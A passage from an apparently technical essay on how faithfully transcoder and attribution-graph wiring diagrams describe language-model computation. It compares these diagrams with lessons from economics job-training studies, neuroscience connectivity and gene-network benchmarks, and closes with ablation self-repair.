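In the example this equals 6, while the prediction error at $p$ is zero. Computing whole Jacobians would take a great deal of compute, but if $v$ is a random vector with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $\|(J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}})\,v\|^2$ gives the same number, and each sample takes little compute. The penalty supplies information that Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 shows is missing from recordings, because a derivative describes how the layer responds to inputs slightly different from the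 recorded ones.

In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising feature and left the ordinary ones slightly distorted. Olah presents this as preliminary and mentions that training could spuriously improve the match by using a feature with large weights and a very negative bias. Such a feature is barely active, so it incurs little penalty, yet it contributes a large gradient whenever it is on. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating that feature makes the layer sensitive to the others as well. The Jacobian then has one large component for the active feature and nine small by-products of superposition that a good transcoder should ignore.

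### How well do real transcoders match?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures the match between two Jacobians by treating each as a list of numbers and taking the cosine similarity of the lists. A score of 1 means the Jacobians agree except perhaps in scale. The memorising transcoder above scores 0.58 at $p$. A public transcoder for a late-middle layer of Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3.

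Nearly all of that came from what they call neuron features, whose reading and writing directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These features alone scored as high as the full transcoder, while the rest scored about 0.05. Keeping only the most active neurons of the original MLP, with no training, matched or beat the transcoder in late layers.

Superposition could explain part of the low overall score, since this measure also counts the small components that Olah thinks a transcoder should ignore. It doesn't explain why features other than neuron features mostly fail to reappear when someone retrains the transcoder from a different random start. Only about 22,000 of the million features in one dictionary had a close match in a second run, and about half of those were neuron features. An edge to a feature that appears in only one training run is weak evidence about the network.

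In one case, causal evidence supports the same conclusion. Some transcoder features in Llama-3.1-8B correspond to neurons that earlier work had linked to addition, and ablating their contributions lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. No other features that wrote to the same part of the activation had strong effects. But when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", the transcoder combined two to four polysemantic neurons into a cleaner "red" feature, so not everything the transcoder adds beyond the neurons is an artifact. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only derivatives and did not measure how well the transcoders predict the effects of larger edits.

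### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues adopted it because neighbouring layers often repeat a feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row, and the cross-layer version collapsed them into features in the first layer.

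*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at a 2026 conference, argues that the same mechanism can delete genuine steps. Its test case is a network that computes "(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)", where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly with no active features in the second. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly.

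The penalty explains why. It applies to the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes with length 1 to each of $N$ layers therefore costs

$$\sqrt{1^2 + \cdots + 1^2} = \sqrt N,$$

while $N$ separate features would cost $N$. For nine layers this is 3 against 9, so training favours features that start early and write everywhere. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas ordinary transcoders had about the same number throughout. This is only indirect evidence, since nobody knows GPT-2's true circuits.

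Commenters on an early version of the work asked whether the skipped step matters if the shortcut always gives the right output, and suggested testing it on inputs outside the training set. One of the researchers replied that two algorithms can agree on every input and still differ, as repeated addition and long multiplication do. The reply is the stronger argument when the goal is a wiring diagram, because the shortcut gives the total effect of an input correctly but implies that editing an XOR result changes nothing, when in the real network that edit changes the answer. The proposed fix is to penalize what a feature writes to each layer separately. One commenter had tried something similar on a Qwen model and saw little difference in how active features were spread over the layers.

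### Edges from weights, with attention frozen

An edge in an attribution graph is the source's activation times its influence per unit, $w_{s\to t}$, which Ameisen and colleagues compute from weights. They run the model on one prompt, replace its MLPs with the transcoder and add the reconstruction error back in as a constant, so that every activation matches the original. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had on this prompt. Everything that now connects one feature to the next is linear, and

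$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^\top\, J_\ell\; e_t.$$

Here $d_{s,\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is what the target reads, and $J_\ell$ adds up all the routes between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

Suppose the source and target are at the same token, and the dot product of the direction the source writes and the direction the target reads is 0.8. One attention head between them attends to this token with a weight of 0.25 and transforms the source's direction into one whose dot product with the target's direction is 2. The influence is $0.8 + 0.25\times2 = 1.3$, so a source activation of 2 gives an edge of 2.6. Apart from a constant bias, the edges into a feature add up to its value before the threshold. These edges don't depend on which features tend to occur together, so the two identical coordinates would get the correct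 edges of 0 and 1 from a single prompt.

The diagram shows reconstruction error as nodes with outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the error is no longer a hidden source of bias, but it can still hide the explanation for a model's behavior. In a malware request written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

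Freezing attention is a larger limitation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. The model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", but the graph doesn't show this. It leaves out any influence that works by redirecting attention. It also leaves out inactive features, so it doesn't show which features kept an important one switched off.

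### Do perturbations confirm the graphs?

The graph is exact for the substitute model, but its accuracy for the original has to be tested, and similar outputs alone would not establish it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* makes the general point that if faithfulness is judged by matching outputs, any two mechanisms that give the same outputs on the tests count as equally faithful. The outputs also often differed when the largest cross-layer transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model replaced the MLPs without any correction for its errors. The resulting model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts.

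They therefore ablated features in the original model and measured the effect on later features. They compared these effects with one feature's influence on another in the graph, along all paths, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts. The comparison used absolute values, so it doesn't show how often the graph had the right sign.

A second test made the same change in the substitute and in the original and compared what followed. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 differ by exactly that much:

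$$1 + 1 - 2\times0.8 = 0.4.$$

The figures are consistent with a response that is roughly the right size but points partly in the wrong direction. The errors compounded over further layers. The direction got worse gradually, while the size could become badly wrong, perhaps because of the frozen normalisation. A graph is therefore more reliable for the next few layers than for a long chain.

These tests also kept attention frozen in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that steering is then "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge, so only the knock-on effects are a real test. Even so, this is direct evidence about effects between features, and CircuitLasso's edges have no such evidence. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, gradients, which use the same kind of information from the weights, also predicted the effects of small edits far better than regression did.

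### Virtual weights and interference

For a diagram that holds across prompts, one can drop the routes through attention and keep only the part that never changes. The virtual weight from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the product of what $s$ writes before $t$'s layer and what $t$ reads:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_\ell d_{s,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t.$$

A diagram read from the weights needs no data beyond what was used to train the transcoder. Its weakness is interference from superposition. Two random directions in a 256-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 in absolute value, and among 4,096 of them, the closest to any given direction will usually exceed 0.2 by chance. A weight produced by this overlap is a real part of the network, since the target feature would respond if someone activated the source by hand, but the two features may never be active together in actual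 text.

Regression can draw an edge between features that occur together even when neither influences the other. Virtual weights tend to have the opposite problem: they can give an edge to features that would influence each other if they were active together, but never are. Ameisen and colleagues found that even among the largest positive virtual weights, a substantial share connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

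Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) examined this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer small enough to study thoroughly. The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But at the token "IN", the largest virtual weight along the direct path to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

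They scored each weight in two ways. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises without it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the predictions, for better or worse. If $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) and $p$ is the model's probabilities, effectiveness is

$$\tfrac12\,E\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

For a weight that adds $a$ to the logit of a single token, this is $\tfrac12 a^2 p(1-p)$ on one input. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.5 gives 0.125. Adding 3 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 gives 0.00045, so a weight three times as large has an effect almost 300 times smaller. This is why the "utions" weight does little damage despite its size.

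Some large weights were informative. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters. In another case, the largest weights were misleading. A feature that responds to line breaks had its largest positive weights from positions in the text, but position also reached the feature through attention with nearly the opposite effect, so the two effects added up to roughly a constant.

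Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms. The model's loss at the end of training was about 3.3.) Pruning by weight size did much worse. But keeping 30% of the virtual weights still leaves about 100 million edges for a single layer, because writing them all out turns 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights helped on average. Turner and colleagues conclude that better features would improve sparsity more than a better way to score weights.

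The dictionaries can also add edges that don't reflect any computation in the network. If one layer's SAE has a single feature for a concept and the next layer's SAE splits it into five, the diagram gets five edges where the network merely passes the concept along. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, reduced this problem by letting later layers reuse the features of earlier ones. On their benchmark, which removes edges and measures the damage to the output, scores normalized by the number of possible edges improved by about 60%. The raw scores were worse in most layers, because sharing features also creates more possible edges. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports that pruning can produce small, readable circuits that misdescribe the model, even in networks trained to have mostly zero weights.

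### Weighting by how often features meet

A cheaper way to suppress interference is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together. The expected residual attribution (ERA) and its target-weighted version (TWERA) do this for a source $i$ and a target $j$ with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$:

$$\mathrm{ERA}_{ij} = E\big[\mathbf 1(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{TWERA}_{ij} = \frac{E[a_j a_i]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

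ERA averages the source's contribution over all tokens, counting only those where the target is active. TWERA gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, since weak activations are often hard to interpret. Suppose the target has an activation of 1 on one token in ten and is otherwise inactive:

| Source | Virtual weight | Source's activation when the target is active | ERA | TWERA |
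|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.02 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| D | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The interference from B disappears, as intended. But C now ranks first despite its tiny weight, because it is so active, and D gets no edge even if it keeps the target switched off. Ameisen and colleagues noticed both problems in real diagrams. Both measures also ignore influence that travels through attention. They bring back some of regression's dependence on the dataset, but a source with a virtual weight of zero still scores zero, however often it is active alongside the target.

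In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested whether TWERA helps predict steering effects. Two features in one of their models both respond to "green" and promote green-related words. TWERA connects the first mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes and the second to features for naming colours. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the second feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the first made no difference. The first did matter when they asked for the hex value of green.

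They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features in which only one would steer the model on a given prompt, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates. A score of 0 means the right feature always came first, and random guessing gives 0.5:

| Information about each feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
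| Activating texts, plus its strongest later features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Adding the later features to the activating texts raised the correct answer's average rank by about a quarter of a place in a list of four. With only ten groups, the gain is small and uncertain, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. The experiment tests whether edges make a feature's role easier to guess, but doesn't test individual edges.

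### What can the weights settle?

The weights show whether a direct route exists between two features and how strong it is, even when the features don't vary independently. Regression can't do this for near-copies or for features that are always active together. The weights could therefore rule out many false edges in a regression diagram. For the edge from "hunger/thirst" to "-self" in GPT-2, one could multiply what the first feature writes by what the second reads, then add the routes through the attention heads and the MLP between them. A total near zero on every sentence would confirm that the edge is spurious.

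The weights don't show whether the features are units that the network uses. That depends on how the dictionary was fitted, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most features in the transcoders they examined, other than neuron features, had little support from the MLP's own derivatives. An edge computed with frozen attention patterns also fails to predict the effect of an edit that changes those patterns. None of these studies fitted regression edges to the same features, so they don't show how many of CircuitLasso's edges would match the weights.

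## What have other fields learned by checking observational estimates against experiments?

Interpretability researchers have not yet checked regression edges between SAE features by changing the earlier feature, but economists have run the equivalent check since the 1980s. They take a programme already evaluated in a randomized experiment, estimate its effect again from ordinary survey data, and compare the two estimates.

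### A job-training programme with a known effect

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration in the United States gave 9 to 18 months of guaranteed work to people with very poor job prospects: women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, ex-offenders and school dropouts. Ten sites assigned places at random among qualified applicants, so the later difference in earnings between those who got a place and those who did not estimates the programme's effect. That difference was $886 a year for men and $851 for women.

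LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, put the randomized control group aside and replaced it with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). He then estimated the effect by regression, as an economist without an experiment would have done. These are his estimates for men:

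| Variables in the regression | PSID men as comparison | CPS men as comparison | Randomized controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$15,578 | −$8,870 | $886 |
| Age, schooling, race | −$8,067 | −$4,416 | $798 |
| The same, plus earnings in 1975 | −$2,119 | −$1,102 | $802 |
| All recorded variables | −$1,228 | −$805 | $662 |

The choice of variables hardly matters when the trainees are compared with the randomized controls. But when they are compared with the survey groups, the estimated effect is negative, although the programme raised earnings. In 1975, before the training, the trainees earned about $3,100 on average, while the men in the survey groups earned $19,100 (PSID) and $13,700 (CPS). Whatever kept the trainees poor before the programme also affected their earnings afterwards, so the regressions have omitted-variable bias. Controlling for earlier earnings removes most of the error,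 but the estimate still has the wrong sign.

The experimental benchmark is also uncertain. The $886 estimate for men has a standard error of $476, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −$50 to $1,820. An observational estimate of $300 would have been hard to reject because it falls within that interval.

### A test that needs no experiment

LaLonde also asked whether an economist could have recognised the bad estimates without the experiment. One check, which economists now call a placebo test, is to run the same regression with 1975 earnings as the outcome. Training that starts later cannot have affected those earnings, so the estimated effect should be zero. For the PSID men, with age, schooling and race in the regression, the estimated effect on 1975 earnings was −$7,624, which is a good reason to distrust the −$8,067 estimate for 1978.

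The placebo test did less well on two of the comparison groups for women. In one, LaLonde used PSID women who had received welfare in 1975. Adjusting for age, schooling and race gave an effect of $870, only $19 from the experimental result. But the same regression gave a placebo estimate of about −$1,500 for 1975 earnings, so a careful economist would have rejected an estimate that happened to be right. The other group included only those welfare recipients who were also out of work in the spring of 1976. Its placebo estimate was only −$100 and its effect estimates barely changed from one regression to another, even though they were about $2,100 too high.

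Calónico and Smith (2015), in *The Women of the National Supported Work Demonstration*, point out a flaw in how this narrower group was chosen. Random assignment of the women began in January 1976, so choosing comparison women by whether they had a job that spring selects on an outcome. Women who are out of work after the programme starts tend to earn less later, which makes the trainees look better by comparison. This resembles controlling for a feature downstream of the cause. A placebo test on 1975 earnings can't detect the problem because the selection is based on employment in 1976.

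### Comparing only comparable people

Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, thought the regressions failed largely because they used thousands of men who were nothing like the trainees. They selected comparable men with the propensity score, the probability that someone with characteristics $x$ is in the programme:

$$p(x) = \Pr(T = 1 \mid X = x),$$

where $T$ is 1 for trainees and 0 for the survey men. Among people with the same score, the recorded characteristics have the same distribution in both groups. One can therefore compare people with similar scores instead of looking for people who match on every characteristic at once. If the recorded characteristics include everything that affects both participation and earnings, the average effect on the trainees is

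$$E\big[\,E(Y \mid T=1,\, p) - E(Y \mid T=0,\, p)\,\big|\, T=1\,\big].$$

They fitted the score with a logistic regression and discarded survey men whose scores fell outside the trainees' range. They then divided the rest into bands of similar scores and checked that the characteristics balanced within each band. If the characteristics didn't balance, they added squares and interactions to the regression and tried again. Finally, they averaged the differences in earnings within each band, weighted by the number of trainees. For example, if 20 trainees were in a band with a difference of $500 and 80 were in a band with a difference of $2,000, the estimate would be $1,700.

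This procedure discarded 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men. Calónico and Smith explain that keeping them does harm because a linear regression fits best where most of the data are. Here, most of the data come from men with steady jobs, and a line fitted to them may be wrong for men who have hardly worked.

Dehejia and Wahba also restricted the sample to men with earnings data for both 1974 and 1975. That left 185 trainees and raised the experimental benchmark to $1,794. Grouping men into score bands gave estimates of $1,608 with PSID men and $1,713 with CPS men. Matching each trainee to the man with the nearest score gave $1,691 and $1,582, and ordinary regression gave $731 and $972. All four score-based estimates are within about $200 of the benchmark, but each has a standard error above $1,000, so some of that closeness is luck.

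Overlap was still poor in the PSID. Nearly 100 trainees had scores above 0.8, but only seven PSID men did, so the estimate for more than half the trainees depended on seven people. The extra year of earnings also mattered. Without 1974 earnings, estimates from score bands ranged from −$1,023 to $482 for the PSID groups and from $1,234 to $1,588 for the CPS groups. Dehejia and Wahba note that, even without an experiment, such a disagreement between comparison groups would be a warning sign that something was missing.

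### How fragile was the success?

*Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (Smith and Todd, 2003) reanalysed the data and found the estimates highly sensitive to the variables in the propensity score and to the choice of sample. The method that did best compared changes in earnings instead of levels. Smith and Todd attribute this to constant differences between participants and the comparison group, such as living in different regions or having their earnings measured differently, which cancel out when changes are compared.

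Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that each combination of trainees and comparison group needs its own formula for the score, chosen to balance the characteristics. He did this for three samples: LaLonde's, his own with Wahba, and a smaller one that Smith and Todd had drawn from it. Then he tried each formula on the other samples:

| Sample | Experimental result | Comparison group | Own formula | Formulas chosen for the other samples |
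|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde | $886 | CPS | $880 | −$1,419, −$473 |
| LaLonde | $886 | PSID | $863 | −$37, $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | $1,794 | CPS | $1,589 | $1,283, $1,867 |
| Dehejia and Wahba | $1,794 | PSID | $1,869 | $1,313, $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd | $2,717 | CPS | $2,705 | −$77, $184 |
| Smith and Todd | $2,717 | PSID | $2,711 | $417, $1,494 |

The estimates with their own formulas are much closer to the benchmarks than one would expect from standard errors of about $800 to $1,500. The last column is more informative. Dehejia accepts that the results for LaLonde's sample, and to a lesser extent for Smith and Todd's, are too sensitive to use. He argues that this is how the method should work, because researchers can see the instability without an experiment, and careful ones would not rely on the results.

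Calónico and Smith found that even the original failures were partly due to the data. LaLonde's files on the women had disappeared, so Calónico and Smith rebuilt the data from the raw surveys. A plain linear regression with age, schooling, race and 1975 earnings then gave estimates within $200 of the experimental results for two comparison groups. In LaLonde's own tables, the same regression is off by about $500 and $700 for those groups. The rebuilt PSID groups are somewhat larger than his, and Calónico and Smith could not fully explain why.

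### The same data after four decades

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, applied ten estimators to Dehejia and Wahba's sample, several of them based on machine learning. They also trimmed the sample to improve overlap, which costs less precision than one might expect. With $N_1$ trainees and $N_0$ comparison men, the standard error of a simple difference in means is proportional to

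$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N_1} + \frac{1}{N_0}},$$

so with 185 trainees, cutting the comparison group from 15,922 men to 185 raises it by only about 40%.

After trimming, the methods mostly agreed with each other. With CPS men their estimates centred on the experimental result for the trimmed sample, $1,911. With PSID men, the estimates had ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming. Afterwards they were all negative, while the experimental result was $306, though the standard errors were too large to establish a difference. Agreement among methods therefore means only that they are all estimating the same adjusted difference,

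$$E[Y \mid T=1] - E\big\{E[Y \mid T=0, X] \,\big|\, T=1\big\}.$$

This equals the programme's effect only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, participation is unrelated to what they would have earned without the programme. Economists call this condition unconfoundedness.

Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test with 1975 earnings as the outcome, adjusting for 1974 earnings and the other characteristics. The estimated effect was near zero with the randomized groups. With the survey groups, every method estimated a large negative effect, even when the comparison group was the CPS men who had reproduced the experimental result for 1978. Imbens and Xu suggest that the well-known success in reproducing that result gave researchers "a false sense of confidence".

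The average also hid large errors. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect for each trainee given their characteristics. These estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experimental data but from −$5,667 to $7,102 in the untrimmed CPS comparison, even though the two averages were close. Trimming made the two sets of estimates roughly agree. A population coefficient in a wiring diagram can hide large errors in the same way.

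By contrast, Imbens and Xu reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players that recorded six years of earnings before each win. Players differed in ways that probably depended on how many tickets they bought and whether they answered the survey, but after adjustment there was no sign of remaining bias in the placebo tests. Six years of earlier data on the outcome, earnings, seem to have captured most of the differences between players.

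### Beyond job training

Comparisons of this kind are now called within-study comparisons, because the experimental and observational estimates share a treatment group or a control group. Calónico and Smith describe two ways to measure the bias. One is to subtract the experimental estimate from the observational one. The other is to compare the randomized controls with the survey group. Neither group received the training, so any difference that remains after adjustment is bias.

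Twelve later comparisons were more favourable. In *New Findings from Within-Study Comparisons*, Cook, Shadish and Wong (2008) found that two designs reproduced the experimental results. One was regression discontinuity, which applies when a cutoff on a score decides who gets the treatment, and compares people just above and below the cutoff. The other carefully matched whole groups, such as schools, preferably in the same area. They also criticised the early comparisons, in which the survey group and the randomized controls differed in where people lived, when and how researchers tested them, and how they measured the outcome. Some of the apparent bias therefore came from comparing different quantities, which can also happen when researchers compare a CircuitLasso edge with an ablation.

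Advertising is a useful test of whether more data solves the problem, because platforms record far more about their users than surveys do. In 2019 Brett Gordon and colleagues compared observational estimates with 15 randomized advertising experiments at Facebook, and found that the observational methods often missed the experimental effects despite extensive data on users' demographics and behaviour. In 2023 Gordon and two co-authors repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 variables per user, using propensity scores and double machine learning, a flexible relative of double selection. Neither method did well, though double machine learning came closer. The platform's software chooses who sees an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, so the people who see it already differ from those who don't in how likely they are to respond.

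Across these studies, the best signs of success were several earlier measurements of the outcome, comparison groups that overlap with the treated group, and a good understanding of who gets treated. Placebo tests are worth running, but they are a better reason to reject an estimate than to accept one:

| Comparison | Placebo test | Observational estimate |
|---|---|---|
| PSID men, LaLonde | failed | far too low |
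| PSID women on welfare, LaLonde | failed | $19 from the experiment |
| PSID women on welfare and out of work, LaLonde | passed | about $2,100 too high |
| CPS men, Imbens and Xu | failed | close to the experiment |

### Wiring diagrams of neurons

Neuroscientists have tried to infer which neurons connect to which from recordings of their activity. In 2020 Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete showed that this can fail even with unlimited data from every cell in the circuit. In strongly recurrent circuits, where neurons excite each other in loops, the methods they studied inferred connections between highly correlated neurons that were not connected.

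Loops produce these correlations because they keep patterns of activity going. Suppose a fraction $g$ of a shared pattern survives from one moment to the next, while fresh random input arrives all the time. The variance of the pattern is then

$$\frac{1}{1-g^2}$$

times the variance of the input. For $g = 0.5$ this is 1.3, and for $g = 0.95$ it is about 10. In the second case the shared pattern dominates the recordings, and all the neurons that take part in it rise and fall together.

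Even when neurons are strongly correlated, a regression that includes every neuron could distinguish real connections from false ones if its equation were exactly right. Das and Fiete found that false connections appear when the fitted model differs from the circuit's real dynamics, as any model of a real brain will. Feature wiring diagrams have the same problem, because the features are strongly correlated and the regression equation is slightly wrong.

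A transformer has no loops within a single pass, since each layer runs once, but the residual stream and feature splitting also produce strong correlations. Recording every variable is therefore not enough. Das and Fiete propose using a simple suppressive input to push the circuit far from its usual state, then inferring the connections from its activity in that state. This is an intervention, though a much cruder one than changing each neuron in turn.

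### Gene networks

A gene network describes which genes raise or lower the activity of others. Biologists can test it by suppressing one gene in a cell and measuring the activity of the rest. *CausalBench* (2022) is a benchmark with more than 400,000 measurements from cells perturbed in this way. It scores a predicted network by whether its edges match strong measured effects and by how many real effects the network omits.

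Direction is one of the difficulties. Suppose gene B raises gene A by 0.5 per unit, A has no effect on B, and both also vary independently with variance 1. Regressing B on A gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)} = \frac{0.5}{0.25 + 1} = 0.4,$$

an edge that runs the wrong way. A snapshot of cells doesn't reveal which gene acts first, but suppressing A would leave B unchanged. In a transformer the order of the layers rules out this mistake.

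In the *CausalBench* experiments, methods that used the perturbation data did not outperform methods that used only observational data. Methods from causality research did no better than other methods. Results on synthetic data had suggested otherwise. A year later, in *The CausalBench challenge*, Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues (2023) reported on a machine learning contest to infer gene networks from the same kind of data.

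These results mean that adding interventional data to a general network-fitting method may achieve little if the method doesn't use the data well. Testing particular edges directly avoids that problem. Interventions are no less informative as a result, since the benchmark relies on perturbations to judge every network. The gap between synthetic and real data is also a reason to be cautious about CircuitLasso's results on InterpBench's synthetic circuits.

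Perturbing a cell measures total effects, including indirect ones, so suppressing A can change C even if the correct network has no edge from A to C. Anyone who scores a feature diagram by ablation also has to account for this.

### Which lessons apply to a transformer?

Economists can never observe the same person both with and without training, but a researcher can run a network on the same prompt twice, once with the feature changed, and take the difference. That difference has no sampling error for that prompt and that edit, unlike the men's benchmark of $886. If only a few edges matter, measuring them is easier than arguing about whether the regression meets its assumptions.

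Unmeasured characteristics, the suspected main source of error in the job-training data, are also less of a threat here, because a researcher can record the whole residual stream. The process that assigns a value to a feature is fully known too, because it consists of the model's earlier layers and the SAE's encoder.

Overlap remains a problem. Suppose a feature is active in 100 sentences, and in 90 of them the other features in its layer guarantee that it is active. Its propensity score on those 90 is 1, so no comparable sentence exists in which the feature is off. A regression would extrapolate from very different sentences, much as LaLonde's regressions extrapolated from men with steady jobs. Trimming those 90 would leave ten sentences and an estimate that applies only to them. One could screen a diagram by training a classifier to predict each feature from the rest of its layer and marking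 the edges of any feature that is almost perfectly predictable. Comparable prompts alone aren't enough, since even within groups of similar prompts, Guo and colleagues' coefficients were far larger than the effects of small edits.

Placebo tests carry over well and require only the recordings. A feature can't influence earlier tokens, so the later feature's activations before the earlier feature first becomes active can serve as a placebo outcome, like earnings in 1975. For the edge from "hunger/thirst" to "-self", the test is whether "-self" tends to be more active *before* a word about hunger in sentences with stronger hunger activations. If it does, the two features are related for some reason other than the edge. Passing this test would not prove the edge, because a common cause could arise at the same token as the earlier feature, after the placebo outcome.

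Dehejia's sensitivity check is equally easy to run. One can refit the diagram with another penalty, another set of texts or a different selection of predictors, and distrust edges that change greatly. Edges that stay the same can still be wrong, just as LaLonde's estimates for the women who were out of work were stable but wrong.

The economic comparisons all assume that the experiment and the observational estimate measure the effect of the same treatment, which is a much less secure assumption in a network. The survey comparison used the same trainees as the experiment, so the training was identical, and economists could reasonably blame the observational estimate if the two disagreed. Setting a feature by hand may create an activation that no text would ever produce, so the intervention can measure something different from what the feature does in ordinary use.

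## When is the intervention, not the regression, misleading?

Suppose a regression gives the edge from $a$ to $y$ a weight of 1, but ablating $a$ leaves $y$ unchanged. With the two identical coordinates, a conflict like this arose because the regression was wrong. In the next network the regression is right. A signal $s$, which is never negative, reaches $a$, and a backup $b$ supplies whatever $a$ fails to deliver:

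$$a = s, \qquad b = \max(0,\, s - a), \qquad y = a + b.$$

| Ablated, with $s = 1$ | $a$ | $b$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct effect of $a$ on $y$ is 1 per unit, which matches the regression estimate. Ablating $a$ measures its total effect, which is zero because the response of $b$ offsets the direct effect. Anyone who trusted the ablation would delete a correct edge. Ablating $b$ alone also changes nothing, so someone who tested the components one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

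### Compensation after an ablation

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this behaviour in language models. When they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, which switches units off at random and so encourages a network to develop backups. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads in models of several sizes and families, and found it widespread but incomplete.

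Ablation can miss much of a component's contribution when other components compensate for its loss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help write the answer, "Mary". Ablating all three lowered the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads raised their contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual ablations added together.

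Gong and colleagues also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can match an irrelevant component in its activation, gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. They therefore score each head by how much its ablation effect grows when the main heads are removed. This score ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact model.

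The backups do not respond to just any large disturbance. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, their score no longer identified the backups. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a vision model, using control edits the same size as an ablation but unrelated to what the ablated block computed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports compensation in Pythia-410M even without deletion, when rounding the heads' weights to 4 bits weakens them but leaves them active.

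Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components aren't dormant at all. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons and measured the contribution $E$ of each later component to the verdict. Within the normal range it followed a straight line,

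$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda,$$

where $\lambda = 1$ leaves the signal alone, $\lambda = 0$ removes it and $\lambda = -1$ gives it the value for the opposite answer. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A component with a negative slope works against the signal all the time, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. The evidence comes from one task, and from components chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. But seven of the ten heads that the authors could test on GPT-2's recipient-naming task also followed the line, all with negative slopes.

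If this account is right, much of the conflict between ablation and regression is just the difference between a total and a direct effect. A backup that activates only past a threshold is a harder case, because an ablation may trigger it even when a small edit does not.

If intervening on a feature leaves the model's answer unchanged, that is weak evidence against an edge from it to a feature in the next layer, because layers after the second feature can restore the answer. Those layers can't change the second feature itself, so they can't explain why it fails to respond.

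### Activations that no text produces

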